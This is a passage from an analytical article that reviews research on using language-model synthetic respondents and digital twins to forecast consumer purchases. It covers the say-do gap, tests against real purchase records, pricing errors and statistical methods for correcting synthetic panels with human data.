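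A longer prompt can make this worse. Gui and Toubia give the example of a customer who has just read an article about sugar and sees Coke on sale at $4.99 with a soda tax. From the prompt alone, the researcher might be testing the price, the article or the sugar content, and each test holds different things constant.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't imply that future models will choose the wrong interpretation. A developer could train a model to treat every price in such a prompt as set by an experimenter, and the same prompt would then give the right answer for a pricing study. The argument shows that the user has to specify how the price was set, either in the prompt or through training.

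### A chatbot that persuaded models but not people

In *From Synthetic to Human* (2025), Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes of the MIT Media Lab compared how the same environmental messages affected 1,200 American adults, 1,200 simulated participants based on those adults, and 1,200 fully synthetic participants with invented profiles.

Each participant filled in a questionnaire before and after receiving a message about climate change and plastic. Some read a fixed statement, while others had a conversation of up to five rounds with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot asked about their lives and adapted its arguments. The messages used one of four approaches, such as asking participants to imagine their future selves or appealing to their sense of right and wrong.

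The outcomes were mostly beliefs, intentions and self-reported habits. Participants also chose from six sustainable and six ordinary products, and the researchers recorded whether they shared the message. Nobody tracked what participants later bought or threw away, so the experiment measures changes only in what people say and in a few choices they made within the survey.

An earlier version of the paper, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), gives detailed results for the 1,129 people who passed its checks. The table shows changes in the chatbot comparison as percentages of each scale.

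| Outcome | People | Simulated from real people | Fully synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to behave sustainably | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption score | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

Real people barely changed their answers, but both artificial groups changed theirs a great deal. Basing the artificial participants on real people's details reduced most of the errors, but the predicted rise in intentions was still about 10 points too high.

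The last row is the strangest because the artificial participants reported having used much less plastic after a short conversation, which can't change past use. People's reports hardly moved. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models were giving socially desirable answers. The result also resembles the confounding in the price test, since the message seems to have changed the participant's past behavior, much as a new price changed what the customer had supposedly paid last time.

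Before testing any messages on people, the researchers also screened seven approaches on 15,000 simulated participants and kept the four that looked most persuasive. Almost none of these had a detectable effect on people. One exception was the future-self message in the personalised chat, which slightly raised intentions. With so many outcomes and conditions, a few small effects could easily arise by chance.

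People never saw the three rejected approaches, which might have done no better, so this doesn't prove that the screening chose badly. But it does show that synthetic screening can select approaches that have almost no effect on people. Several of the correlations between how people and synthetic participants ranked the four approaches were strongly negative, but they mean little because they rest on four data points and the human effects were close to zero.

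### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence for simulated experiments comes from a *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026). They collected 70 preregistered US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They used GPT-4, now long superseded, to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer after reading each message, then estimated each message's effect by comparing the simulated answers across conditions.

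These estimates correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of .85. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training ended, so the model can't simply have memorized the results. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

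But the effects the model predicted were systematically too large, about twice the size of the real ones, according to Bickley. If a new label raises real consumers' purchase intention by 2 points, a synthetic panel with this fault would show a rise of about 4.

A high correlation across many experiments also doesn't guarantee that a model can choose the best message within one. Suppose two messages in one experiment raise support by 1 and 2 points, and two messages in another raise it by 9 and 10. A model predicts 4 and 2 points for the first pair, and 20 and 18 for the second. It picks the weaker message in both experiments, but its predictions still correlate with the real effects at .97 because it correctly predicts larger effects in the second experiment.

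Comparing five claims for the same body wash is a harder task, and megastudies resemble it more closely because they test many treatments against the same outcome. In a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found correlations lower than .85, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. That accuracy is useful if the company would otherwise have experts vote on the claims.

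Effects that depend on a combination of changes appear harder to predict. *The AI interviewer*, a study of language models that conduct interviews, summarises work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a claim about recycled packaging might work better at a low price than at a high one.

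The experiments in the main archive were surveys, so a successful prediction usually means predicting a change in people's answers, and predictions of a change in behaviour need to be tested separately.

### Effects on what people do

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, ran that test using an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and action. To measure action, they gave participants a task that could earn up to eight planted trees, which required effort but was not a purchase.

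Li and Ji simulated every participant with three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), all since superseded. They scored the models on how far each simulated answer was from the real person's answer and how far each message's simulated effect was from its real effect, both on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Average error in individual answers | Average error in effects |
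|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Conventional regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in estimating the effects were twice as large. The regressions had the advantage of learning from the human data. Still, checking only individual answers would have made the two methods look nearly equal. Similarly, Gui and Toubia report that the original Twin-2K-500 digital twins predicted individual answers well but reproduced only about half of the overall effects in 11 behavioural economics experiments.

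Making individual answers more accurate could make the estimated effects of a message less accurate. Li and Ji tried several prompts for simulating people who had received no message, as a company would have to do before a launch. The prompt that matched those people best included the answers of six similar real participants. In the full experiment, that prompt increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons, even though the six participants had received the same message as the simulated one. For tree planting, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7.

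Another prompt had the model work out the person's values and sense of obligation before answering. It reduced the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons, but a developer who chose prompts by how well they matched individual answers would have rejected it. Across countries, a model's error in matching people's answers was also almost unrelated to its error in estimating the effects (correlation of .10). Li and Ji found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

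The simulation's errors were largest for action. Belief in climate change and the number of trees planted correlated at .11 among people, .39 among GPT-4o mini's simulated participants, and .75 among simulated participants with the prompt about values. Choi and colleagues' misinformation study compared two survey answers, so this result is better evidence that simulated consumers act on their opinions too consistently.

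The models also seemed to capture little of how a particular message leads to action. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the simulated effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but those on tree planting followed no consistent pattern. Telling the model that actions change less than attitudes reduced the error for one message, made almost no difference for another and increased it by 8 points for a third.

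Li and Ji acknowledge that larger or newer models might do better, and climate messages may not resemble advertisements. Their result still undermines the common sales argument that a synthetic panel can be trusted to predict the effect of a change because it reproduces existing survey answers.

### Choosing a message and setting a price

A rough ranking of effects can be enough when a company has already decided to change something. If one of ten claims will go on the AuraFoam label and all ten cost the same to print, the best claim still ranks first even when synthetic respondents double the size of every effect.

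The size of the effect matters when the company could keep its current label. Suppose a redesign pays for itself only if it raises sales by 3 points, and the best claim would raise them by 2. A panel that doubles the effect will show a 4-point gain, leading the company to choose a redesign that loses money. Li and Ji suggest using simulated effects to screen ideas and guide later human studies. Those studies should include the current label, because a synthetic panel may exaggerate the benefit of every alternative.

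Ranking is much less useful for prices. The company already expects a lower price to attract more buyers, and its question is how many more. That depends on the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price and greater than 1, the most profitable price is

price = unit cost × ε / (ε − 1)

With a unit cost of $3 and a true elasticity of 2, AuraFoam should sell for $6. If a panel's responses imply an elasticity of 4, the formula gives $4, and the company earns 25 percent less than it would at $6. If the responses make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, with an elasticity of 1.25, the formula gives $15, and the company earns 36 percent less.

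Synthetic respondents can overstate or understate the effect of a changed price or message. Models have tended to exaggerate the effects of messages, but confounding in the price test of GPT-4o mini probably hid or reversed the effect of price. Halving every simulated effect might therefore improve forecasts for a new message but worsen those for a new price.

An accurate forecast of survey answers may also lead a company to choose the wrong message. In Li and Ji's human data, the messages that changed beliefs most were not the ones that led people to plant more trees. The correlation between the two effects was −.03, although chance variation in the measured effects would bring any real correlation closer to zero. If advertising works in a similar way, a company could choose the claim that most improves opinions of AuraFoam without selling any more bottles.

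## The case for building on purchase records, and the tests against actual purchases

A model can learn from purchase records instead of what people say they will buy. Retailers already have these records from loyalty cards and online accounts. Suppose a shopper tells every survey that recycled packaging matters to her, but her receipts show that she has bought the cheapest body wash on the shelf for two years. A persona based on her answers will favor AuraFoam, and one based on her receipts probably won't. In terms of the earlier equation, the developer tries to match L directly to B instead of S.

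Receipts avoid several causes of the say-do gap. They record only what people paid for, and they already reflect the effects of products being out of stock and shoppers forgetting their plans. A language model may add to these records because it can read product descriptions. For example, it might recognise that lavender and chamomile washes appeal to similar people, and apply what it learned about one to the other.

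Optimists have a second idea, which is to ask the model to predict a consumer instead of playing one.

### Predicting other people

People predict others' good deeds more accurately than their own. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study by Epley and Dunning (2000) of students' predictions about a charity daffodil sale. Of the students, 83 percent said they would buy a daffodil, but the students expected only 56 percent of their peers to do so. 43 percent bought one.

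In the second study, 90 percent of eligible students said they would vote in a US presidential election. The eligible students then each gave another student relevant facts about themselves, such as their interest in the election. The other students predicted from these facts that 67 percent would vote, and 61 percent did. The facts resembled a short persona, but the other students used them to predict what a person would do rather than to play the part of that person.

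Buying a charity daffodil and voting both make people look good. For a product that doesn't, such as an ordinary body wash, someone else's prediction may be little better than the buyer's own. The students' predictions about others were still too high.

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o described a population better than it role-played one, which points to the same conclusion for language models. But they checked the results against survey answers, and testing the idea for sales requires recorded behaviour.

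### Predicting 276 field experiments

A field experiment changes something in people's real circumstances and measures what they do. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) took 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers on such experiments in leading economics journals. They gave a model a description of the experiment behind each conclusion and had it choose among the true finding, its reverse and an unrelated alternative, usually that there was no relationship. One question was whether housing vouchers raise employment, lower it or make no difference.

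GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, chose the correct finding 78 percent of the time when it first reasoned about what would decide the outcome, and 75 percent when it didn't. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. But most of the true findings were effects, so someone who always ruled out "no relationship" and guessed between the other two options would be right about half the time.

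GPT-4o's accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024, after its training data ended. This is evidence against memorisation, though economists often circulate drafts long before publication. Repeating the questions wouldn't remove the errors, because the model got the same conclusions wrong, about 18 percent of the total, on nearly every attempt.

This is evidence that a model can predict behaviour without role-playing a person. It is of limited use for sales forecasts because the test covered only the direction of an effect. The researchers removed any numbers from the conclusions, so "increases income by 30%" became "increases income".

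### Rocha's study of 2,500 households

Adriana Rocha's 2026 study gave models real purchase histories. According to her article in Research World, the study grew out of December 2025 interviews with Peruvian families and their digital twins. A synthetic 86-year-old grandmother said she would manage her budget with smartphone apps, but her real counterpart, aged 84, didn't own a mobile phone.

Rocha first tested whether models could follow a specified personality. Across 2,700 synthetic respondents, the specified personality correlated at .83 with the one they expressed in a questionnaire. She then specified 12 decision-making tendencies, such as how strongly a person dislikes losses, and the models followed these less closely, with a correlation of .50. Neither stage tested whether the models resembled real people.

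The third stage used *The Complete Journey*, a public data set with two years of grocery purchases by 2,500 US households. Rocha calculated 39 behavioural attributes for each household, such as average basket size and brand loyalty. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then predicted how the households would respond in 22 shopping scenarios. She tried six ways of describing a household, including raw behavioural data alone and the same data with a personality profile.

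In a second article, Research World's *Why Your AI Persona is Lying to You*, Rocha reports that removing personality profiles from the behavioural data raised every model's accuracy, by 17 to 160 percent. She attributes this to models treating a personality score as a character to act. If a household has bought the same brands for two years but its profile rates it as open to new experiences, the model plays an adventurous shopper and ignores the purchases.

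A simpler possibility is that the profiles were wrong, which would lower accuracy even if the model used them sensibly. *The Complete Journey* contains no personality tests, so the profiles can't be these people's own scores, and neither article explains where they came from.

The models also did better with attributes such as price sensitivity, where the average correlation with the "true" answers was .31. For shopping frequency and basket size it was .12, which corresponds to between 1 and 2 percent of the variation. Rocha suggests that price sensitivity is part of how some people see themselves. Coupon clippers talk about being coupon clippers, so a model has a description to work from, but people don't think of themselves in terms of how many times a week they shop.

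This is a discouraging result for sales forecasts, which depend on how often people shop and how much they buy.

### Where the "true" answers came from

Two of Rocha's examples raise doubts about what the third stage measured. In one, the household's supermarket completely reorganises its layout. The model's response was to grumble and adapt, whereas the household's data "suggested" much more frustration and perhaps a change of shop. But receipts don't record frustration, and Rocha doesn't say that the household's supermarket had been reorganised. In the other, she writes that the ground truth "predicted" a large basket and exploratory behaviour on a Saturday trip.

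At least in these scenarios, the "true" answers therefore seem to be inferences from the household's attributes rather than records of what it did. Rocha doesn't explain in her articles how she made the inferences, and the full paper is available only on request.

If she derived the answers by rule, the study measures how closely the models' answers match her rules. Raw behavioural data would then have a built-in advantage, because they contain the attributes that the rules use. Price sensitivity might also score well simply because a model can easily infer that a price-sensitive household will switch to a cheaper brand. It is much harder to infer what an average basket of $47.30 implies about a Saturday trip.

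The same doubt applies to what Rocha calls the Brand Loyalty Wall. When a price rose, the models switched brands to save money, even when simulating households that had always bought the same brand. That may well be unrealistic, but a household's past loyalty shows how it will respond to a price rise only if it has already faced one.

### What the households bought next

Kim and colleagues used the same data set but tested the models against later purchases. They built personas from each household's first 39 weeks of records and compared the simulated trips with what the household bought in weeks 40 to 53. They ran the test on two panels of 150 households with three recent models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

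Their main measure was a hit rate. For each product category in a simulated basket, they calculated the share of the household's real trips that included it, then averaged the shares. If a simulated basket contains milk and soap, and the household bought milk on six of its next ten trips and soap on one, the hit rate is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35.

| How the basket was chosen | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| From the household's past purchase rates, without a language model | .307 |
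| By a language model with those rates in its persona | .291 |
| By copying one of the household's earlier trips | .288 |
| By a simulated shopper following fixed rules | .263 |

The language models did as well as copying an earlier trip, which is the result Kim and colleagues emphasise, but slightly worse than simply drawing categories from the household's past purchase rates. The models had received categories drawn from those same rates as suggestions, so on this measure they added nothing to the records.

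Simple benchmarks also do well when tested against survey answers. In Moon and colleagues' noodle study, predicting the average human purchase rate for every promotion gave an error of 1.3 percentage points, smaller than any model's.

The language models were more useful when they didn't have a household's own records. Given only a description of the household and average purchase rates for its age group, they predicted how demographic groups differ in what they buy with a correlation of .28, compared with .16 for the age-group rates alone and .13 for a regression trained on 383 other households. In the Russian results, the models predicted which age and gender groups bought alcohol more often (.56), but they got the pattern for the retailer's own brands backwards (−.81).

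None of this tests whether the models can predict how much people buy, because Kim and colleagues told them how large each US trip should be. For the Russian trips, the models chose the size themselves, and their choices correlated with real trip sizes across groups at only .20. Applying the age pattern from the US data gave a correlation of .77.

The choice of benchmark strongly affects how impressive such results look. *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) describes the simulated shop behind this work. Lee developed the platform and is one of Kim's co-authors. The shop's synthetic shoppers beat a list of its best-sellers by about 3 points in hit rate, but that list is a weak benchmark because it uses no information about the household. TwinStore also offers concept tests with a five-point purchase scale, but Lee validated simulated receipts for existing products, not the concept-test ratings.

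The evidence on price is weak too. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, a price rise of 1 percent reduced a product's sales by 1.09 percent. That is within the range found in other studies of real sales, but the range is very wide, from 0.70 to 2.62 percent. At a unit cost of $3, the earlier pricing formula gives AuraFoam a price of $4.85 with an elasticity of 2.62 and about $36 with an elasticity of 1.09.

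### Training on transactions

The studies above put purchase data in the prompt. In *MALLES*, Wu, Liu and Deng (2026) instead trained language models further on sales records covering 119,252 customers and 3,361 product categories. For each of 1,000 real purchases, they then gave the simulator the customer's history, the competing products and their prices, and had it choose a product and a quantity.

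The simulator picked the right product 70 percent of the time, or 77.5 percent when it also received recent averages for the whole market. In a separate test, a model without the extra training on purchases was right about 20 percent of the time, so the training clearly taught the simulator something about purchases.

The result is harder to evaluate because Wu and colleagues compared their simulator only with others based on language models. One of these, designed for financial decisions, chose the right product more often (80 percent) but made much larger errors in quantity. Wu and colleagues don't report how often customers bought the same product as last time. Lee found that 73 percent of the products in real grocery trips were repeat purchases, so a rule that always predicted the last purchase might be hard to beat.

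Every test case was also an actual purchase, so a simulator that wrongly predicted that every customer would buy something would not score any lower. The 77.5 percent therefore measures how well the simulator predicts which product someone chooses once they have decided to buy. It can't show whether training on transactions removes the say-do gap.

### Logged shopping sessions

Online shops also record visits that end without a purchase. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 31,865 sessions on Amazon, where several of them work. At each step, they gave a model the page and the customer's earlier actions and had it predict the next action, such as a search, a click or leaving the site.

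The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.9 percent of actions correctly. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 17.3 percent after training on other sessions and on invented explanations for the customers' actions. Newer models have since replaced both.

Strict scoring makes these percentages look worse than they are. In a similar test, *Customer-R1* (2025) counts a predicted search as correct only if the search box and the exact words also match. A model could fail most such tests and still predict total sales well.

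The more relevant question is whether the session ended in a purchase. Lu and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of real purchases that a model finds (recall) with the share of its predicted purchases that are real (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 20 percent and the trained Qwen model 34 percent. About 13.9 percent of all sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same mix, always predicting a purchase would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.139, for an F1 of about 24 percent. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than that, and the trained model did better. This supports the optimists' view that behavioural data help, though from a very low starting point.

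Predicting one action at a time can still produce unrealistic sessions, in which a simulated customer browses endlessly or hardly clicks at all. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, therefore trained a model to make whole sessions realistic. (Several of them work for the online retailer Alibaba.) For each type of action, such as clicking on a product or buying it, they penalised the model by

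|simulated count − real count| / (real count + 0.1)

If a real customer clicked on four products and bought one, a simulated customer who clicked on eight and bought none would receive a penalty of 4/4.1 + 1/1.1, or about 1.9. A second part of the score rewarded interest in the right kinds of products. Tang and colleagues report that this made simulated sessions more realistic than earlier methods did. For a sales forecast, matching the number of purchases is a better goal than matching each click.

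### Customers who don't buy

Sales forecasts also depend on predicting who will leave without buying. Chen studied this with 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a verified payment. At several points in each conversation, a language model read everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages.

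For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages showed almost the same level of interest as the real ones. For those who didn't, 25 percent of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. The simulated customers were nearly twice as likely as the real ones to be weighing up the offer.

Telling the model that it could be impatient or uninterested made its average level of interest more accurate, but the model then made eventual buyers too reluctant and still couldn't distinguish them from people who refused. These simulated customers had only demographic profiles, so the study doesn't show whether purchase records would help. It does show that a simulator should be tested on people who refused as well as people who bought, because receipts alone don't record refusals.

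### Products that don't exist yet

Forecasting that people will buy what they bought last period works well for milk, but it is useless for a new product like AuraFoam because it predicts no sales. A language model could therefore add the most to purchase records when a product is new. The records might show who buys scented body wash, who pays extra for it and who often tries new brands, and the model could relate those habits to the concept slide.

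Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained on many categories can guide the launch of a new product, and they report a test in categories that were missing from its training data. But the training categories included "Laundry Detergent & Care" and the test categories included "Laundry Cleaning", so the model didn't have to generalise very far. In another test, on laundry detergent, the hit rate was 55 percent after training on similar categories, 61 percent after training on detergent itself and 15 percent after training on unrelated text. This is good evidence that buying patterns carry over between related categories. But all the products were already on sale, and customers may have known them for years.

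Kim and colleagues' test excludes new products because its simulated shop stocks only eight products in each of the 30 best-selling categories. A better test would use launches that are already in the records. Researchers could hide all purchases of a product launched in week 40, give the model its description and the households' earlier purchases, and ask it to predict which households will try the product. The benchmark would be the average trial rate of earlier launches in the same category. Past purchases don't show how households feel about a new feature such as fragrance capsules, and even this test would rarely cover such features, because most launches are minor variations on familiar products.

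### A synthetic panel, a human survey and sales

No published study appears to compare a synthetic panel, a human survey and later sales for the same products. The nearest equivalent is Verasight's comparison of synthetic polls, real polls and votes in 14 Senate races. Maier and colleagues compare synthetic panels with human surveys for 57 products, but have no sales figures.

The consultancy BCG advises companies to run such comparisons themselves, with a synthetic panel and a human panel side by side in two or three product categories, plus a behavioural check where possible. It suggests a sales pilot, an experiment in the market or conjoint analysis as the check. The first two can reveal a say-do gap, but conjoint analysis can't, because it usually relies on hypothetical choices.

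A reliable comparison would need many products. If synthetic scores correlated with sales at .50 across 57 launches, the 95 percent interval would run from about .27 to .67, so a human survey would have to predict sales much better or much worse for the difference to be clear. The comparison should also include some concepts that scored badly with people, which a company could try in a few shops.

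## Whether the errors can be corrected before a forecast is made

Human survey answers are biased too, but forecasters use them because conversion rates correct much of the bias. A calibrated synthetic panel could in principle be no worse than a human one, but it needs its own conversion rates, and few companies have the data to estimate them.

### Why human conversion rates don't transfer

Suppose a synthetic panel rates the AuraFoam slide, and the forecaster applies the conversion rates that turned the human panel's answers into a trial rate of 28.1 percent.

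| Answer | Conversion rate | Human answers | Expected buyers | Synthetic answers | Expected buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 0.75 | 20% | 15.0% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Probably will buy | 0.25 | 40% | 10.0% | 35% | 8.75% |
| May or may not buy | 0.10 | 25% | 2.5% | 35% | 3.5% |
| Probably will not buy | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Definitely will not buy | 0.02 | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
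| Total | | 100% | 28.1% | 100% | 20.6% |

The forecast falls by 7.5 points even though the consumers have not changed. The rate of 0.75 comes from people who answered "definitely" themselves, and the share who buy when a language model answers "definitely" for them could be quite different.

Synthetic respondents don't buy anything, so a forecaster can't check their answers against their later purchases, as Sun and Morwitz did with households. With digital twins, the forecaster can match each twin's answer to the purchases of the person it represents. With ordinary personas, the forecaster has to compare across products and find the five rates that best reproduce the trial rates of past launches. That takes at least five launches, and far more if the panel's answers are similar from one product to the next.

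A simpler method is to fit a straight line through past synthetic scores and trial rates:

forecast = average trial + r × (SD of trial / SD of scores) × (score − average score)

Here r is the correlation between scores and trial rates across products, and SD is the standard deviation. The typical error that remains is

SD of trial × √(1 − r²)

Calibration removes a constant bias, because the formula uses only a score's distance from the panel's own average. A panel that is 30 points too low on every product therefore forecasts as accurately as an unbiased panel with the same r. But calibration can't raise r. If trial rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, a forecaster who always guesses the average is typically off by 8 points. A panel with an r of .5 reduces that error to 6.9 points, and one with an r of .3 reduces it only to 7.6. So the defence of biased panels holds only if the panel's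 scores separate good sellers from bad ones and its bias stays the same for the next product.

### Adding a small human sample

A company without past launches can still correct the panel against people's answers. It puts the question to a large synthetic panel and to a small group of people, and also to synthetic versions of those same people. Then

corrected average = synthetic average + average of (human answer − synthetic answer)

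Suppose 45 percent of 10,000 synthetic respondents say they will buy AuraFoam. Of 100 real people, 62 percent say so, compared with 46 percent of their synthetic versions. Adding this 16-point difference to the original 45 percent gives a corrected figure of 61 percent, close to the 60 percent that a large human panel would give.

This removes the replication error, apart from chance, but not the say-do gap. On its own, the correction makes the sales forecast worse. If 28 percent of people then buy, the forecast goes from 17 points too high, at 45 percent, to 33 points too high, at 61 percent. But the company can now use its human conversion rates. Correcting the share of each answer in the same way turns the synthetic 10, 35, 35, 15 and 5 percent back into roughly 20, 40, 25, 10 and 5, and applying those rates returns the forecast to about 28 percent.

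Those conversion rates came from products with known sales, and a company can't remove the second error without such products. The useful sample size is therefore the number of launches. If forecasts for 12 past launches missed by amounts with a standard deviation of 8 points, the company would know the average miss to within about 2.3 points (one standard error). Even after correcting for that average, its forecast for the next product would typically be off by about 8 points.

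### How much the synthetic answers contribute

The 100 people in the example gave 62 percent without a model, so the correction is worth making only if it is more precise than their plain average, which has a standard error of 4.9 points. If a synthetic answer doesn't predict the answer of the person it represents, the corrected figure has a standard error of 7.0 points, because the difference between human and synthetic answers contains noise from both. When human and synthetic answers vary equally, the correction improves precision only if they correlate above .5 across individuals.

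Statisticians therefore multiply every synthetic answer by a weight, λ, which they choose to minimise the error. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. With the best weight and a very large synthetic panel, the variance of the corrected average is

variance of human answers × (1 − r²) / number of people

where r is now the correlation between people's answers and those of their synthetic versions. At .20, the correlation that Peng and colleagues found for their twins, 100 people are worth about 104.

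*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of about this size. The study used four small models, since replaced by newer ones, and compared their answers with human answers to three questions from large US surveys, one about diet and two about economics and politics. Without correction, four ways of generating answers missed the human average by 35 to 86 percent. With 100 human answers and the best weight, the error fell to between 3 and 5 percent. Nearly all of that improvement came from the human answers, because the synthetic ones increased the effective number of people by at most 14 percent. With a weight of 1, the synthetic answers reduced the effective number by about a third.

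For some questions, the method offers no improvement. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, tested it on GPT-4o's answers to Twin-2K-500 questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to a 2024 US election survey. Both models have since been superseded. The best weight to give the model's answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions in the first set and 40 of 133 in the second. Correction alone cut the average squared error by 3.6 percent in the first set and 1.5 percent in the second.

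They got more out of the models by using them to decide how many people to ask each question. Their rule is to recruit in proportion to the square root of the variance that remains after correction, so a question with four times as much remaining variance gets twice as many respondents. Combining the rule with the correction cut the squared error by 11.4 and 10.5 percent, which is equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer human responses. That reduction matters to a company that runs surveys constantly, but the company would still need most of its human respondents.

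Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, report much larger savings, of 25 to 80 percent of the human data in a conjoint study of COVID-19 vaccines. They learn how people's choices relate to the model's choice and the product's features, then replace each model choice with a predicted human one rather than adjusting an average. Choices are probably easier to predict than opinions because they depend on features everyone can see, such as a vaccine's effectiveness. Without the correction, adding model answers to 50 human responses saved nothing, and with most models the estimates got worse as more model answers were added. The benchmark was again survey choices.

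A large synthetic panel also makes uncorrected results look far more certain than they are. If 60 percent of 10,000 synthetic respondents say yes, the 95 percent interval is 59 to 61 percent, even if the human figure is 40 percent. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, propose limiting the number of synthetic answers used to calculate the interval. They use past questions with known human results to find how many synthetic answers they can include before the intervals miss too many of those results. That number then sets the width of the interval for a similar new question.

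In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) use the probabilities that a model assigns to each option instead of repeatedly sampling its answers, which cuts the computation about twentyfold. This method estimates the model's answers more precisely but does not bring them closer to people's answers.

### A correction tested on recorded choices

The most encouraging result comes from *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2025), written mostly by Amazon employees. The researchers first applied Wang and colleagues' method to a conjoint survey in which customers chose between shops with different delivery terms. They learned the correction from 10 percent of the customers for one test product and used a model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 or a specially trained Qwen3-4B, both superseded) to answer for the rest. The corrected choices gave better estimates of how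 much each feature mattered than the 10 percent alone, and reduced the error about twice as much as pooling human and raw model choices.

The two models gave almost identical results after correction, so it is unclear how much either contributed. A correction that used only the delivery terms, with no model choices, might have done nearly as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The second test used a field experiment in which an online shop had added new features to its faster delivery options in some parts of the United States but not others, and had recorded how each option's share of orders changed. The share using same-day delivery fell by 0.6 percentage points.

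Zhang and colleagues created more than 17,000 personas and had each one choose a delivery option for 42 past orders. The raw choices moved in the right direction but by far too much, apparently about 350 basis points. The researchers had no individual human choices to correct them with, only the shares for each area. They therefore learned a weight for each combination of persona and order, so that

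share of an option in an area = Σ weight × (1 if the model chose that option, otherwise 0)

came as close as possible to the real shares in 10 percent of the areas. If the model chose same-day delivery too often for some kinds of customer and order, those combinations ended up with lower weights. The researchers then applied the weighting to the other 90 percent of areas and compared the change in places with and without the new features.

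| Source of the estimate | Effect on same-day share, in basis points |
|---|---|
| People in 10% of areas | −57 ± 27 |
| Model choices in the other 90%, corrected by weighting | −65 ± 10 |
| Model choices in the other 90%, corrected by a second method | −39 ± 9 |
| People in the other 90% | −60 ± 9 |
| People in all areas | −60 ± 8 |

The correction dealt with both parts of the error at once because the benchmark was recorded choices. The resulting estimate of −65 is close to the truth, but the people in 10 percent of the areas had already given an estimate of −57, which is closer. The synthetic choices seem to add precision rather than accuracy, narrowing the margin from 27 to 10.

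That precision is hard to trust. The second method, which predicted the human choice for each order directly, had an equally narrow margin, but its interval of −48 to −30 excludes the true effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their margins don't account for the possibility that the correction has the wrong form. A company that had run the experiment in only 10 percent of areas would have had an interval of −84 to −30 from the human data. That range contains both corrected estimates, −65 and −39, so the company couldn't have told which correction to believe.

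The experiment was also about a choice between delivery options at a shop people already used. No one has tested whether the same approach can predict how many people will try an unfamiliar body wash.

### What breaks a correction

Change over time is one threat to the correction. When Zhang and colleagues used the first day of the experiment to predict the effect over the whole experiment, they estimated −17 from the human data alone and −24 from the corrected model choices. The actual effect was −60. The use of same-day delivery changed by up to 40 percent of its initial level during the experiment, and the method did not account for this. Predicting later weeks, as a launch forecast must, is much harder than filling in missing regions.

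A correction learned from one product category could also fail in a new one, as Brand and colleagues' training on laptop answers did for tablets. Research World's *Synthetic data get on board but do it wisely* mentions a study of how people saw Land Rover in which synthetic answers didn't match real ones, and concludes that such models need constant updating with real data. Ye and Yoganarasimhan could predict fairly well from a question's wording how much uncertainty a model would leave, with rank correlations of .73 and .48 on questions their predictor hadn't seen. Such predictions can help a company decide how many people to survey about a new category, but the company still has to survey them because the predictions don't give the direction of the error.

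Changing the prompt can invalidate a correction. In the Colgate-Palmolive study, the human average rating was 4.0. Gemini averaged 3.6 with personas and the most favourable reference statements, so the correction would be +0.4. Without personas, Gemini averaged 4.1. An analyst who dropped the personas but kept the correction would report 4.5.

Updates to the model can do the same, even if no one at the company changes anything. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn of unpredictable updates and advise researchers not to assume that past performance will continue.

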